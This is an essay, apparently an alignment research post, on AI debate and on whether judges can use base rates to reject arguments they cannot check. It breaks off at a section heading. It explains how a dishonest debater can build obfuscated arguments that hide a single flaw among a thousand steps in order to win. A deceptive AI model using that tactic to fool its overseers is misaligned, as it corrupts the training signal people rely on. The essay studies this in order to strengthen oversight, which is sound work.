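# Whether AI debate judges can use base rates to reject arguments they cannot check

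## Arguments nobody can refute, and how mathematicians dismiss proofs unread

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for or against an answer, and a weaker judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) decides between them. Sometimes nobody refutes an argument, but verifying it would take more effort than the judge can give, and the judge still has to decide whether to accept its conclusion. A dishonest debater can win by writing something long and impenetrable if the judge accepts such arguments, but debate stops being useful on the hard questions that motivated it if the judge rejects them all.

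Mathematicians meet a version of this problem when strangers send them proofs of famous conjectures. They dismiss most of these without finding the mistake, because such proofs have almost always been wrong. They are relying on a base rate, the share of arguments of a given kind that turn out to be sound. Under the corresponding policy for a debate judge, base-rate rejection, the judge refuses to credit an unchecked argument because most arguments of its kind are unsound, and does not have to name the error. Whether a judge could follow this policy is an open question, and the answer depends partly on features of mathematics that debate may not share.

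### How AI debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards each debater for winning. After training, developers can take an answer from the system without staging a debate. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the paper also proposes training a second model to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

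Whether debate works depends on which strategy wins. Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because the opponent would expose a lie. Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't list every consideration for and against each place, but if both are strong and always pick their best reply, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

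That is why the judge might need to inspect only a small part of a large argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One debater, the proposer, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the critic, reviews it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one step, which calls an outside library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the version in production behaves differently. The judge can then look up the version without anyone having to explain the whole program.

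In a first, very small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right on 88.9% of the images, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. But six pixels are too few for a long argument, and neither program could misreport a pixel.

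In theory, a debate can settle an argument too long for the judge to check. Suppose a proposer states how many primes there are below some 100-digit number, and also how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false too. The critic points to it, the proposer splits that half again, and after about 330 splits they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues used this kind of narrowing to prove that, with optimal play, a judge capable only of quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the critic has to know which half-count is false at every split, and no real machine could count that many primes. The theorem avoids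 this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The researchers changed the rules to block one dishonest tactic after another. To stop debaters from changing what a vague phrase meant halfway through, for example, they let the opponent cross-examine a teammate who had not seen how the debate continued. But a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this.

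Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it supports a false conclusion and is built so that neither debater can tell which step is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false. But the argument has a great many steps and only a few bad ones, so picking steps at random will probably not find a bad one, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. They also give a general recipe for producing such arguments.

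Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes and is too big for anyone to factor in practice. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime. Quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. The honest debater runs one, reports that RSA-2048 is composite, and backs up the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly.

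Halving the range made the prime count easy to judge, but here it helps the dishonest debater, who picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Together, these claims would mean that RSA-2048 has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which, because the dishonest debater has chosen X to make the two look about equally likely. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim to attack could factor RSA-2048.

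The dishonest debater can also give the same reply as the honest one. Faced with the primality proof, it answers that one of the steps must be wrong, though it cannot tell which. The two cases then look nearly the same to the judge. In each, one debater thinks a flaw in a complicated argument is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other thinks a flaw is too likely. Spot checks do not help much, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If one step in a million is false, a judge who checks a thousand at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. A judge who could check every step would not need a debate because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, the debaters could just write out their arguments in full and let a checker read them.

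But they did not think this example would defeat debate. Proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge of that. The judge could then reason that a capable opponent would have found any mistake in the primality proof, so the failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. Nobody expects a debater to find a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find one is very little evidence. A judge could learn to distrust all arguments that rely on this second kind of failure.

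The physics problems (one about icebergs, one about a train on a circular track, one about a ball on a string) were harder to deal with. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. They looked for features that would identify the dishonest arguments, but both kinds were long and needed every step to hold. Two honest arguments, less than half written out, already had around 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. They also considered whether a dishonest argument would differ from the debater's real reasons for its belief. It would, but so would an honest expert's argument. Someone who knows the answer from years of solving similar problems still has to construct a long explicit argument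 for a lay judge, who cannot inspect that experience.

This is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because it comes from a handful of questions and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still take the problem seriously, because the tactic emerged naturally in those human debates and they think training may well lead to it in some settings. If it does, an honest debater will sometimes face an argument that it cannot refute and that has nothing visibly odd about it. The judge then has little to rely on except what it knows about arguments of that kind in general.

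### The signs, the offer and the list

Theoretical computer scientists are used to that position, especially with P versus NP. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a correct answer. Most experts expect the answer to be no (P≠NP), but nobody has proved it.

*The P-versus-NP page*, a list that the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger last revised in September 2016, has 116 numbered entries. Most claim to prove either that P equals NP or that it does not, so all the proofs on one side must be wrong. A few others argue that the question cannot be settled, and a few do not claim to settle it. According to Woeginger, only one paper on the page has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, survived thorough checking and won general acceptance. That paper, by Mihalis Yannakakis,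 shows that one particular way of trying to prove P=NP cannot work, which leaves the question itself open.

The list is an imperfect track record. For some entries Woeginger links to a refutation or notes that the author withdrew the claim, but for many he names no error. Those proofs count as failures because the field never accepted them, and quite possibly no expert read some of them closely. It would be odd for a correct proof of P≠NP to sit unnoticed among them for a decade or more. Still, part of this base rate comes from earlier dismissals, which could matter more for a less famous question.

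In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, written in January 2008, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains how he decides, in ten minutes or less, whether a complicated solution to a famous old problem is worth reading. If he was too dismissive, people would remember him as the reactionary who ignored a new Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian genius. If he was too patient, he would spend his life proofreading the work of cranks.

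Some of Scott Aaronson's signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong can be checked without knowing any mathematics. One is that the paper was not written in TeX, the standard typesetting program in the field. He estimated that this test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Others are that the paper spends pages on textbook definitions, ignores all previous work, or dwells lyrically on philosophical implications. Some signs take an expert to spot: the method would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false, or it conflicts with a known impossibility result. The last sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem, which he calls the slipperiest sign and often the decisive one. He compares it to a friend blindfolding you, driving you around Boston for twenty minutes and then saying you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs and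 cannot immediately prove him wrong, but you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

So the list goes beyond base rates. A paper that contradicts a proven theorem certainly contains an error, even if nobody has found it, whereas the TeX test relies only on a statistical regularity. Aaronson also acknowledges that a paper can show several signs and be right, or show none and be wrong. People also apply the list differently. The proof that a computer can always test quickly whether a number is prime, which was correct, struck him as plausible when he first read it, while one commenter thought it showed three of the ten signs.

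Aaronson's best-known dismissal came in August 2010, after Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a 103-page proof of P≠NP that was far more competent than the usual attempt. Many people emailed Aaronson for a verdict. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, he offered to add $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the Clay prize for the proof. Aaronson stood to win nothing, though people call the offer a bet. He admitted that he had not pinpointed the flaw, and cited long experience with competent attempts that had failed. One commenter calculated that if making the point was worth $100 to him, the offer implied a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the proof was right.

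Aaronson had not dismissed Deolalikar's claimed proof that P≠NP entirely unread. He mentions a sleepless night with the manuscript in *The ethics of scientific betting*, and in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* he sets out the reasons he could have given at the time for dismissing it. The most important is a sanity check: the author should be able to explain at once why the proof does not also show that certain easy problems are hard. Deolalikar could not, and within days other researchers had found fatal flaws. Lipton (2011) reported in *Deolalikar’s Claim* that a year later Deolalikar still maintained the result and was waiting for a journal's referees.

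The same thing happened faster in August 2017 with a proof by Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn, a respected researcher in the field. Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, explains that experts can react wearily to such news without knowing the error, because the reaction "just means that you know the history". Experts soon noticed that Blum's method, if it worked, would also apply to a function for which its conclusion is false. As with RSA-2048, they now knew there was a mistake somewhere without knowing where, but this time an anonymous commenter traced it to the proof of one crucial theorem. At the end of the month Blum conceded that "The proof is wrong" in a note reproduced in The Register's *P≠NP proof fails, Bonn boffin admits* (2017).

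Some experts go further than Aaronson and do not look at all. *debunking proofs* (2009), a post on a computational complexity blog, explains that the blogger no longer visits the websites that host such proofs, because time is short and arguing with their authors is tiresome. Lipton's *in praise of pnp proofs* (2014), however, denies that reading these papers is a complete waste. He and his co-blogger Ken Regan had spent a good deal of time on them.

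### What the dismissals rely on

Mathematicians can draw on many past cases with known outcomes. P versus NP alone has attracted around a hundred attempted proofs, and none has held up. Aaronson could also test his instincts over the years because in mathematics, he remarks, "sooner or later the truth comes out". This record was stable enough to trust for decades, but such records can go out of date, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 are a very different population from the letters of strangers.

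It was stable partly because people who write failed proofs do not tailor them to the filter, though anyone can learn TeX and delete the passage about philosophical implications. Most of them sincerely believe they have a proof, and nobody rewards them for getting a false one past Aaronson. If that changed, the surface signs would lose much of their value. The signs also depend on habits. When Aaronson suggested in *The ”JVG algorithm” is crap* in 2026 that posting a paper on an unfamiliar preprint site should count as a further sign, a commenter replied that French academics routinely post serious mathematics on a site outside the few he trusts.

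A mistaken dismissal also does little harm. If Aaronson ignores a correct proof, he looks foolish and its author has to wait for recognition, but the theorem stays true and Aaronson can read the paper next month. The wait may be short, because other people read the serious attempts. Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and several leading complexity theorists were working on Deolalikar's manuscript within days, and Aaronson saw little point in cancelling his holiday to duplicate their efforts. His quick guess was safe because people who took longer over the manuscript could correct it. Once the excitement had died down, he said he doubted that this arrangement could continue if proofs of that quality started arriving several times a year.

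A debate judge may lack all of these advantages. It may have no settled cases that resemble the argument it is judging, and its debaters may have learned from its past verdicts which arguments it accepts. Rejecting a true argument may do real harm, and there may be nobody to read the argument later and correct the mistake.

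## The calculation behind rejecting an unchecked argument

A judge can calculate how likely an unchecked argument is to be sound from the base rate, p, and the detection probability, d. The detection probability is the chance that the opponent's attacks and the judge's own checks would have exposed a flaw if there was one. Both numbers are hard to estimate in a real debate.

### What surviving an attack is worth

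Suppose debaters produce 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, and attacks expose the flaw in 95% of the unsound ones. Suppose also that nobody ever refutes a sound argument. Then 500 sound arguments survive along with 25 unsound ones, and a survivor picked at random is sound with probability 500/525, or about 95%. The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, comes from the same count. A fraction p of all arguments are sound and survive, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − d) are unsound and survive anyway, so:

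probability that an unrefuted argument is sound = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Here are three cases. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

| Argument | p | d | Sound survivors per 1,000 | Unsound survivors per 1,000 | Probability that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's proof of a famous conjecture | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | about 500 | about 0.2% |
| A debate argument that the opponent can check | 0.5 | 0.95 | 500 | 25 | about 95% |
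| A debate argument that may be obfuscated | 0.5 | 0.02 | 500 | 490 | about 50.5% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of probability theory in the courtroom, gives a version of Bayes' theorem that makes the differences easier to see. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A sound argument is certain to survive and an unsound one survives with probability 1 − d, so survival multiplies the odds of soundness by 1/(1 − d). This factor is 20 for the checkable argument, 2 for the stranger's proof and 1.02 for the argument that may be obfuscated. Survival therefore raises the odds that the stranger's proof is sound only from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999. It would make the proof as likely right as wrong only if the attack had about a 99.9% chance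 of finding a flaw in an unsound proof.

Forgetting the starting odds is a common mistake called the base rate fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance that the blood was his before the test, the match raises it to about 17%. Someone who forgets the starting odds might put it at 95%. A judge can make the same mistake by trusting an argument because a capable opponent found nothing wrong with it. Looking only at the base rate and ignoring the attack is also a mistake, and would leave the checkable argument at 50% instead of 95%.

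When d is close to zero, however, surviving the attack is almost no evidence, so the judge can ignore the attack with almost no loss and decide by the base rate. With d = 0.02, a base rate of 10% becomes 10.2%, and a base rate of 90% becomes 90.2%.

The assumption that nobody refutes a sound argument is optimistic. Barnes and Christiano noted that in one of their own honest arguments, about icebergs, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one particular claim, because the supporting quotations might not be available. If judges reject 5% of sound arguments and only 2% of unsound ones, an argument that survives an attack is slightly less likely to be sound than one nobody has attacked.

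### Twenty checks of a thousand steps

The figure of 0.02 is the chance (20/1,000) that a judge who checks 20 steps chosen at random from a 1,000-step argument will pick the only false one. To raise d to 0.95 this way, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct an argument in formal logic with one flaw in a thousand steps. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks another statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the second if A is true, and the first if it isn't. Neither debater knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new statement with even odds, and gets four assertions of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and the single false one is equally likely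 to be any of them.

In an ordinary debate, the opponent chooses which step the judge checks, so d may be high even if the judge checks only one. When the argument is obfuscated, the opponent has to guess which step to choose.

The judge also has to know that d is high. If the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake, the judge has to use a lower d and gives a sound argument less credit than it deserves.

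Random checks work much better when an unsound argument must contain many flaws. If about 14% of its steps had to be wrong, 20 checks would catch it 95% of the time. Computer scientists know how to write certain proofs so that something like this holds. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) explains the classic result, the PCP theorem. The theorem turns a problem into a long list of small conditions, and any attempted proof of a false claim must violate at least a fixed fraction of them. A verifier can then be confident in the result after reading a few randomly chosen places, however long the proof is.

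Debaters can't write all their arguments this way. The theorem applies to formal problems whose solutions a computer could check in full in reasonable time, and an argument about icebergs in ordinary language is not in that form. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

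### How sure the judge has to be

A probability of 50.5% does not yet settle what the judge should do. That depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance (crediting an unsound argument) and C_FR the cost of a false rejection (refusing a sound one). If the argument is sound with probability q, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

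q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same rule for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, the threshold is 0.5.

A judge can therefore be right to refuse an argument that is probably sound. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the parallel example of a bank that earns 2% on a legitimate credit card purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase unless it is at least 96% sure that the purchase is legitimate.

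Whether the judge should accept the debate arguments in the table depends heavily on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both mistakes are equally bad, the judge should accept even the argument that may be obfuscated, though only barely. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the judge should accept the checkable argument at 95% and reject the other at 50.5%. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold is about 98%, and the judge should reject both. A low detection probability therefore justifies base-rate rejection only if the base rate is also below the threshold, or very close to it. With d = 0.02 and a false acceptance nine times as bad, the judge should accept an unchecked argument only if about 90% of arguments of its kind are sound.

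Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar choice in their debate protocol. It rejects arguments whose conclusions could change a lot with small errors in the probabilities of their subclaims, because the protocol has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. They describe this as erring "on the side of safety". This approach can reject many correct arguments. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 expects at most one in ten of its acceptances to be wrong, but up to nine in ten of its rejections could be. Among the arguments at 50.5%, about half of the rejections are mistakes, and each mistake may make the wrong side win the debate.

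The threshold also works only if the judge's probabilities are roughly right. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from osteoarthritis screening, where missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is one in three. Patients with a 40% chance of the disease should be flagged, but an overconfident model estimates their chance at 23%, so they lose the benefit of a carefully chosen threshold. For a debate judge, errors in p are the main danger when d is near zero, because the calculation then depends almost entirely on p.

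Some people would object to such verdicts even if the base rates were exact. Legal philosophers discuss a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and nobody knows who stood aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict one picked at random. One explanation in the encyclopedia is that convicting on these grounds gives prisoners no reason to behave, because the innocent one faces the same verdict as the others. Similarly, if a judge rejects every long argument of a certain kind during training, a debater gains nothing by making a sound one. But refusing to credit an argument is more like finding that the prosecution has not proved its case than like convicting someone. I think the concern about incentives is the more serious one for debate.

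### Bad arguments for true conclusions

An argument can be unsound even if its conclusion is true. Most experts already believed that P≠NP when they rejected Deolalikar's proof, and its failure gave them no reason to change their minds.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that separates the probability that an argument is sound from the probability of its conclusion. The paper considers reports that put the risk of some catastrophe, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility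 that the argument is flawed.

For a debate, let q again be the probability that the argument is sound, and let r be the probability that its conclusion is true if the argument is unsound. A sound argument guarantees its conclusion, so:

probability that the conclusion is true = q + (1 − q) × r

If only dishonest debaters made unsound arguments, and only for false answers, r would be zero, and the probability that an argument is sound would equal the probability that its conclusion is true. But honest debaters make mistakes too. If 30% of the unsound arguments that survive have true conclusions, an argument that is 50.5% likely to be sound has a conclusion that is about 65% likely to be true. When the harm comes from acting on a false answer, the judge should compare the 65% with the threshold. When the judge is deciding which arguments to reward in training, soundness also matters, because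 rewarding an unsound argument for a true answer teaches a debater to argue badly.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk that the conclusion rests on a mistake. If two independent arguments are each 50.5% likely to be sound, there is about a 75% chance that at least one is. In a debate, however, the second argument may add very little, because both arguments must be unsound if the conclusion is false, and a debater who can produce one obfuscated argument can probably produce another.

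### Refusing to be persuaded

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a similar policy for ordinary life in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these arguments had to be wrong, and he couldn't tell which. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

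In terms of the formula, Alexander found that his d was close to zero. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he writes, convincingness is no evidence and "I should ignore it and stick with my prior". His prior, though, is a belief about the conclusion, not a success rate for arguments of a certain kind. It also came from the historians, and a judge in a debate about a question nobody has answered may have no such authority to rely on. Alexander uses the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases.

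Jeremy Fantl (2024) goes further in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, arguing that someone can still know an argument's conclusion is false after finding every step compelling and failing to locate a flaw. This knowledge can be more secure for an amateur than for an expert. An amateur should expect to be fooled now and then, so a seemingly flawless argument is weak evidence for its conclusion. An expert who can find nothing wrong has more reason to worry that the conclusion is true.

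One objection to this policy is that it also blocks good arguments. *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, in its review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the book that Fantl was summarizing, warns that people who follow it may ignore the very arguments that could correct their mistakes, which the review calls "ostrich epistemology". It adds that an easily fooled amateur's original belief may also rest on arguments that the amateur was no better at judging. Fantl replies that his principle covers only people who know that the argument is misleading. Someone who wrongly thinks they know will misapply it, just as someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty will misapply the rule that empty guns are safe. That may be a fair defence of the principle, but it is little use to a debate judge, who is holding the debate because the answer is unknown.

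Alexander accepts that only people without his habit can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, though he says they are also more likely to become Velikovskians. He therefore relies on people who don't follow his policy to make these discoveries.

The opponent in a debate was supposed to be such a person. Fantl agrees that an amateur may have to stop rejecting an argument after learning that an expert looked for the flaw and could not find it. A debate judge learns this when a strong opponent fails to refute an argument. The calculation allows for this evidence as long as d, the chance that scrutiny exposes a flaw if there is one, is reasonably large. If ten independent rounds of scrutiny each had an even chance of exposing a flaw and none found one, the probability that a stranger's proof is correct would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. But when a thousand-step argument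 has at most one flaw in an unknown place, the opponent is no better placed than the amateur to find it, and a sound argument could earn that much trust only if someone checked nearly every step.

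## Finding a base rate for a question nobody has answered before

If an opponent has almost no chance of finding a flaw, the judge has to decide by the base rate. When nobody has answered the question before, the judge must take that rate from similar arguments. But the new argument resembles many others in different ways, and their base rates can differ widely.

### One argument, several rates

Suppose a judge has records of 10,000 past arguments, and 60% of them were sound, including 70% of those about chemistry but only 30% of those with more than 500 steps. A debater now offers a 600-step argument about chemistry. If accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the judge should accept this argument based on the rate for chemistry but reject it based on the rate for long arguments. The judge could look only at long arguments about chemistry, but there may be just six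 of those, three of them sound, and perhaps none about the same kind of reaction. If the judge keeps matching on more details, eventually no past cases are left.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises whenever someone can classify a proposition in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. People usually treat it as an objection to frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in some class of cases. Hájek argues that versions of the rival views have the same problem, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So a judge that calls 60% its personal estimate still needs a reason to prefer 60% to 30%. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that, whatever "probability" means, the difficulty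 is deciding which facts about the world should constrain a belief.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The argument is 70% likely to be sound given that it is about chemistry and 30% likely given that it is long, and these figures don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure to act on.

A judge of many debates may be better off than someone with a single case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a reference class, and that statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, the judge could adjust its estimates until they match the observed rates for chemistry arguments, long arguments and many other overlapping classes at once. That would be better than picking one class by intuition.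 But the judge can only do this with arguments whose soundness somebody has established, and it needs to borrow a rate because it has too few of those.

### What a track record requires

A judge could also consider who is arguing. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't assess. He considers the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. The arguments are little help to a judge who can't check them. Agreement helps only if the other experts form their opinions at least partly independently. Ten followers who would repeat whatever their guru said add nothing to his word, and ten copies of one debater may not add much either.

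Goldman argues that novices can use an expert's track record even if they couldn't judge the expert's claims when they were made, because some claims become easy to check later. In his example, almost nobody can work out today whether an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130 will happen, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. A novice can therefore score astronomers without learning astronomy. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, the novice also has some reason to trust the people they have trained.

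A novice can use an expert's track record to judge a disputed claim only if the novice has seen enough outcomes and the expert's skill on those earlier claims carries over to the disputed one. An astronomer with a perfect record on eclipses may still be unreliable on whether there is life on other planets. A debate judge may have trouble with both conditions. If a judge wrongly accepts a debater's argument that a large program has no security holes, people may not discover the mistake until an attacker finds a hole, if they ever do.

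### Where a debate judge could get a rate

The most direct source is a set of questions whose answers researchers already know. They could hide the answers from the judge, run the debates and count how many of the unrefuted arguments were sound. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 400 arguments. Checking whether each one was sound would be a lot of work, because these are by definition arguments that the judge could not verify.

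Knowing the answer saves only part of that work, because some arguments for true conclusions are unsound. Suppose 60% of unrefuted arguments had true conclusions, and 30% of the unsound ones did. Then only about 43% of the unrefuted arguments were sound, by the formula that separates arguments from conclusions.

The larger worry is that questions with known answers are mostly ones that people were able to answer, so flaws in arguments about them may be easier to find, and honest debaters may make fewer mistakes. A debater may also have seen the answer in its training data and so need less argument to reach it. If a judge learned from such questions that 80% of unrefuted arguments are sound, it would have no evidence that the rate holds for questions that human experts can't answer.

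Researchers could instead wait for events to settle a claim, as with Goldman's eclipse. This works for some questions that nobody could answer at the time of the debate. But it favours claims that resolve quickly and visibly, such as a forecast of next month's sales. It can't settle an argument about whether an AI system would behave well in a situation that never arises. The debaters may also have changed by the time the results are in.

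A debater's past record has the same limits. It may also be out of date after only a week, because training continually changes the debater. If both debaters are copies of one model, as they often are in proposals for debate, they share a record, so it cannot help the judge choose between them.

Only one base rate requires no past cases. If researchers pose a yes-or-no question and assign one debater to each answer, exactly half of the debaters' conclusions are true, even when nobody knows which half. The judge therefore doesn't have to assume that a rate measured on easy questions also holds for hard ones. However, this rate covers all the conclusions that debaters defend, and the judge needs a rate for the arguments that are still unchecked at the end of the debate.

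The share of sound arguments among those left unchecked can differ a lot from the share among all arguments. Suppose 1,000 debates produce 1,000 arguments for true answers, all of them sound for simplicity, and 1,000 unsound arguments for false answers. If the judge verifies 700 of the sound arguments and opponents refute 400 of the unsound ones, 300 sound and 600 unsound arguments remain unchecked, so the base rate among them is 33%. If the judge can verify only 100 of the sound arguments, the base rate is 60%. Neither figure can be worked out from the even split alone, and for hard questions nobody knows how many sound arguments a judge would verify. The even split also ends with training, since a system that answers questions without a debate picks its own side.

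Apart from the even split, all these rates come from arguments that somebody could eventually check, but debate is meant for arguments that nobody can check. This problem should be easiest to get around in mathematics, because computers can now check many proofs completely.

### What 722 manuscripts say about the next one

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two relied on. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About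 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Several very different numbers from this release could serve as the base rate for AI-written proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, and that by October 10 OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs besides the three it withdrew.

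| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9.3% (372 of about 4,000) | Problems tried on which OpenAI published a solution or some progress |
| 5.9% (about 234 of 4,000) | Problems tried that OpenAI counts as fully solved |
| 0.4% (3 of 722) | Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day |
| 2.4% (17 of 722) | Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or repaired within four days |

The 9.3% is the share of problems on which the model made progress. A judge evaluating a finished argument needs to know how often such arguments are sound, which depends on what happened with the other 3,628 problems. If the model wrote a confident proof every time and OpenAI discarded the bad ones, at most about 9% of its proofs were sound. If it wrote up only its successes and gave up on the rest, nearly all of its proofs could be correct. A debate judge should worry more about the first case, because no company screens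 a debater's arguments before the judge sees them, and a debater can't give up on defending its assigned answer.

The 0.4% depends mostly on how hard people looked for flaws. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, so the relevant group is the roughly 397 papers without it. The number of withdrawals should be about the number of flawed papers times the probability of detecting a flaw. If a day of checking had a 50% chance of exposing a fatal flaw, three withdrawals would suggest about six flawed papers, or 1.5% of the group. A 10% chance would suggest 30 flawed papers, and a 2% chance would suggest 150, or 38%. The three withdrawals are also weaker evidence than this calculation assumes, because a single mistake led to all of them.

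Repaired proofs complicate the base rate further, because they were unsound as first written but their conclusions survived. A judge might count the 14 repairs as successes if it is assessing the conclusion, but should count them as failures if it is rewarding debaters for sound arguments. Leech and colleagues add that repairs on this scale are normal in frontier mathematics.

Choosing another release by the same company would change the rate again. Leech and colleagues cite a success rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, nearly five times the October rate. The choice of problems could explain much of the difference. Some announcements include no rate. When OpenAI published ten results in the summer of 2026 at a stated cost of less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) remarked that it had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Without that number,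 the ten results are compatible with almost any success rate.

Public lists of AI successes have the same gap. Terence Tao's community wiki tracks AI work on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, classes the wiki as a record of varied activity rather than a test on a fixed set of problems. People add an entry when something noteworthy happens, so the number of attempts is unknown and nobody can calculate a success rate.

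### How quickly a rate goes out of date

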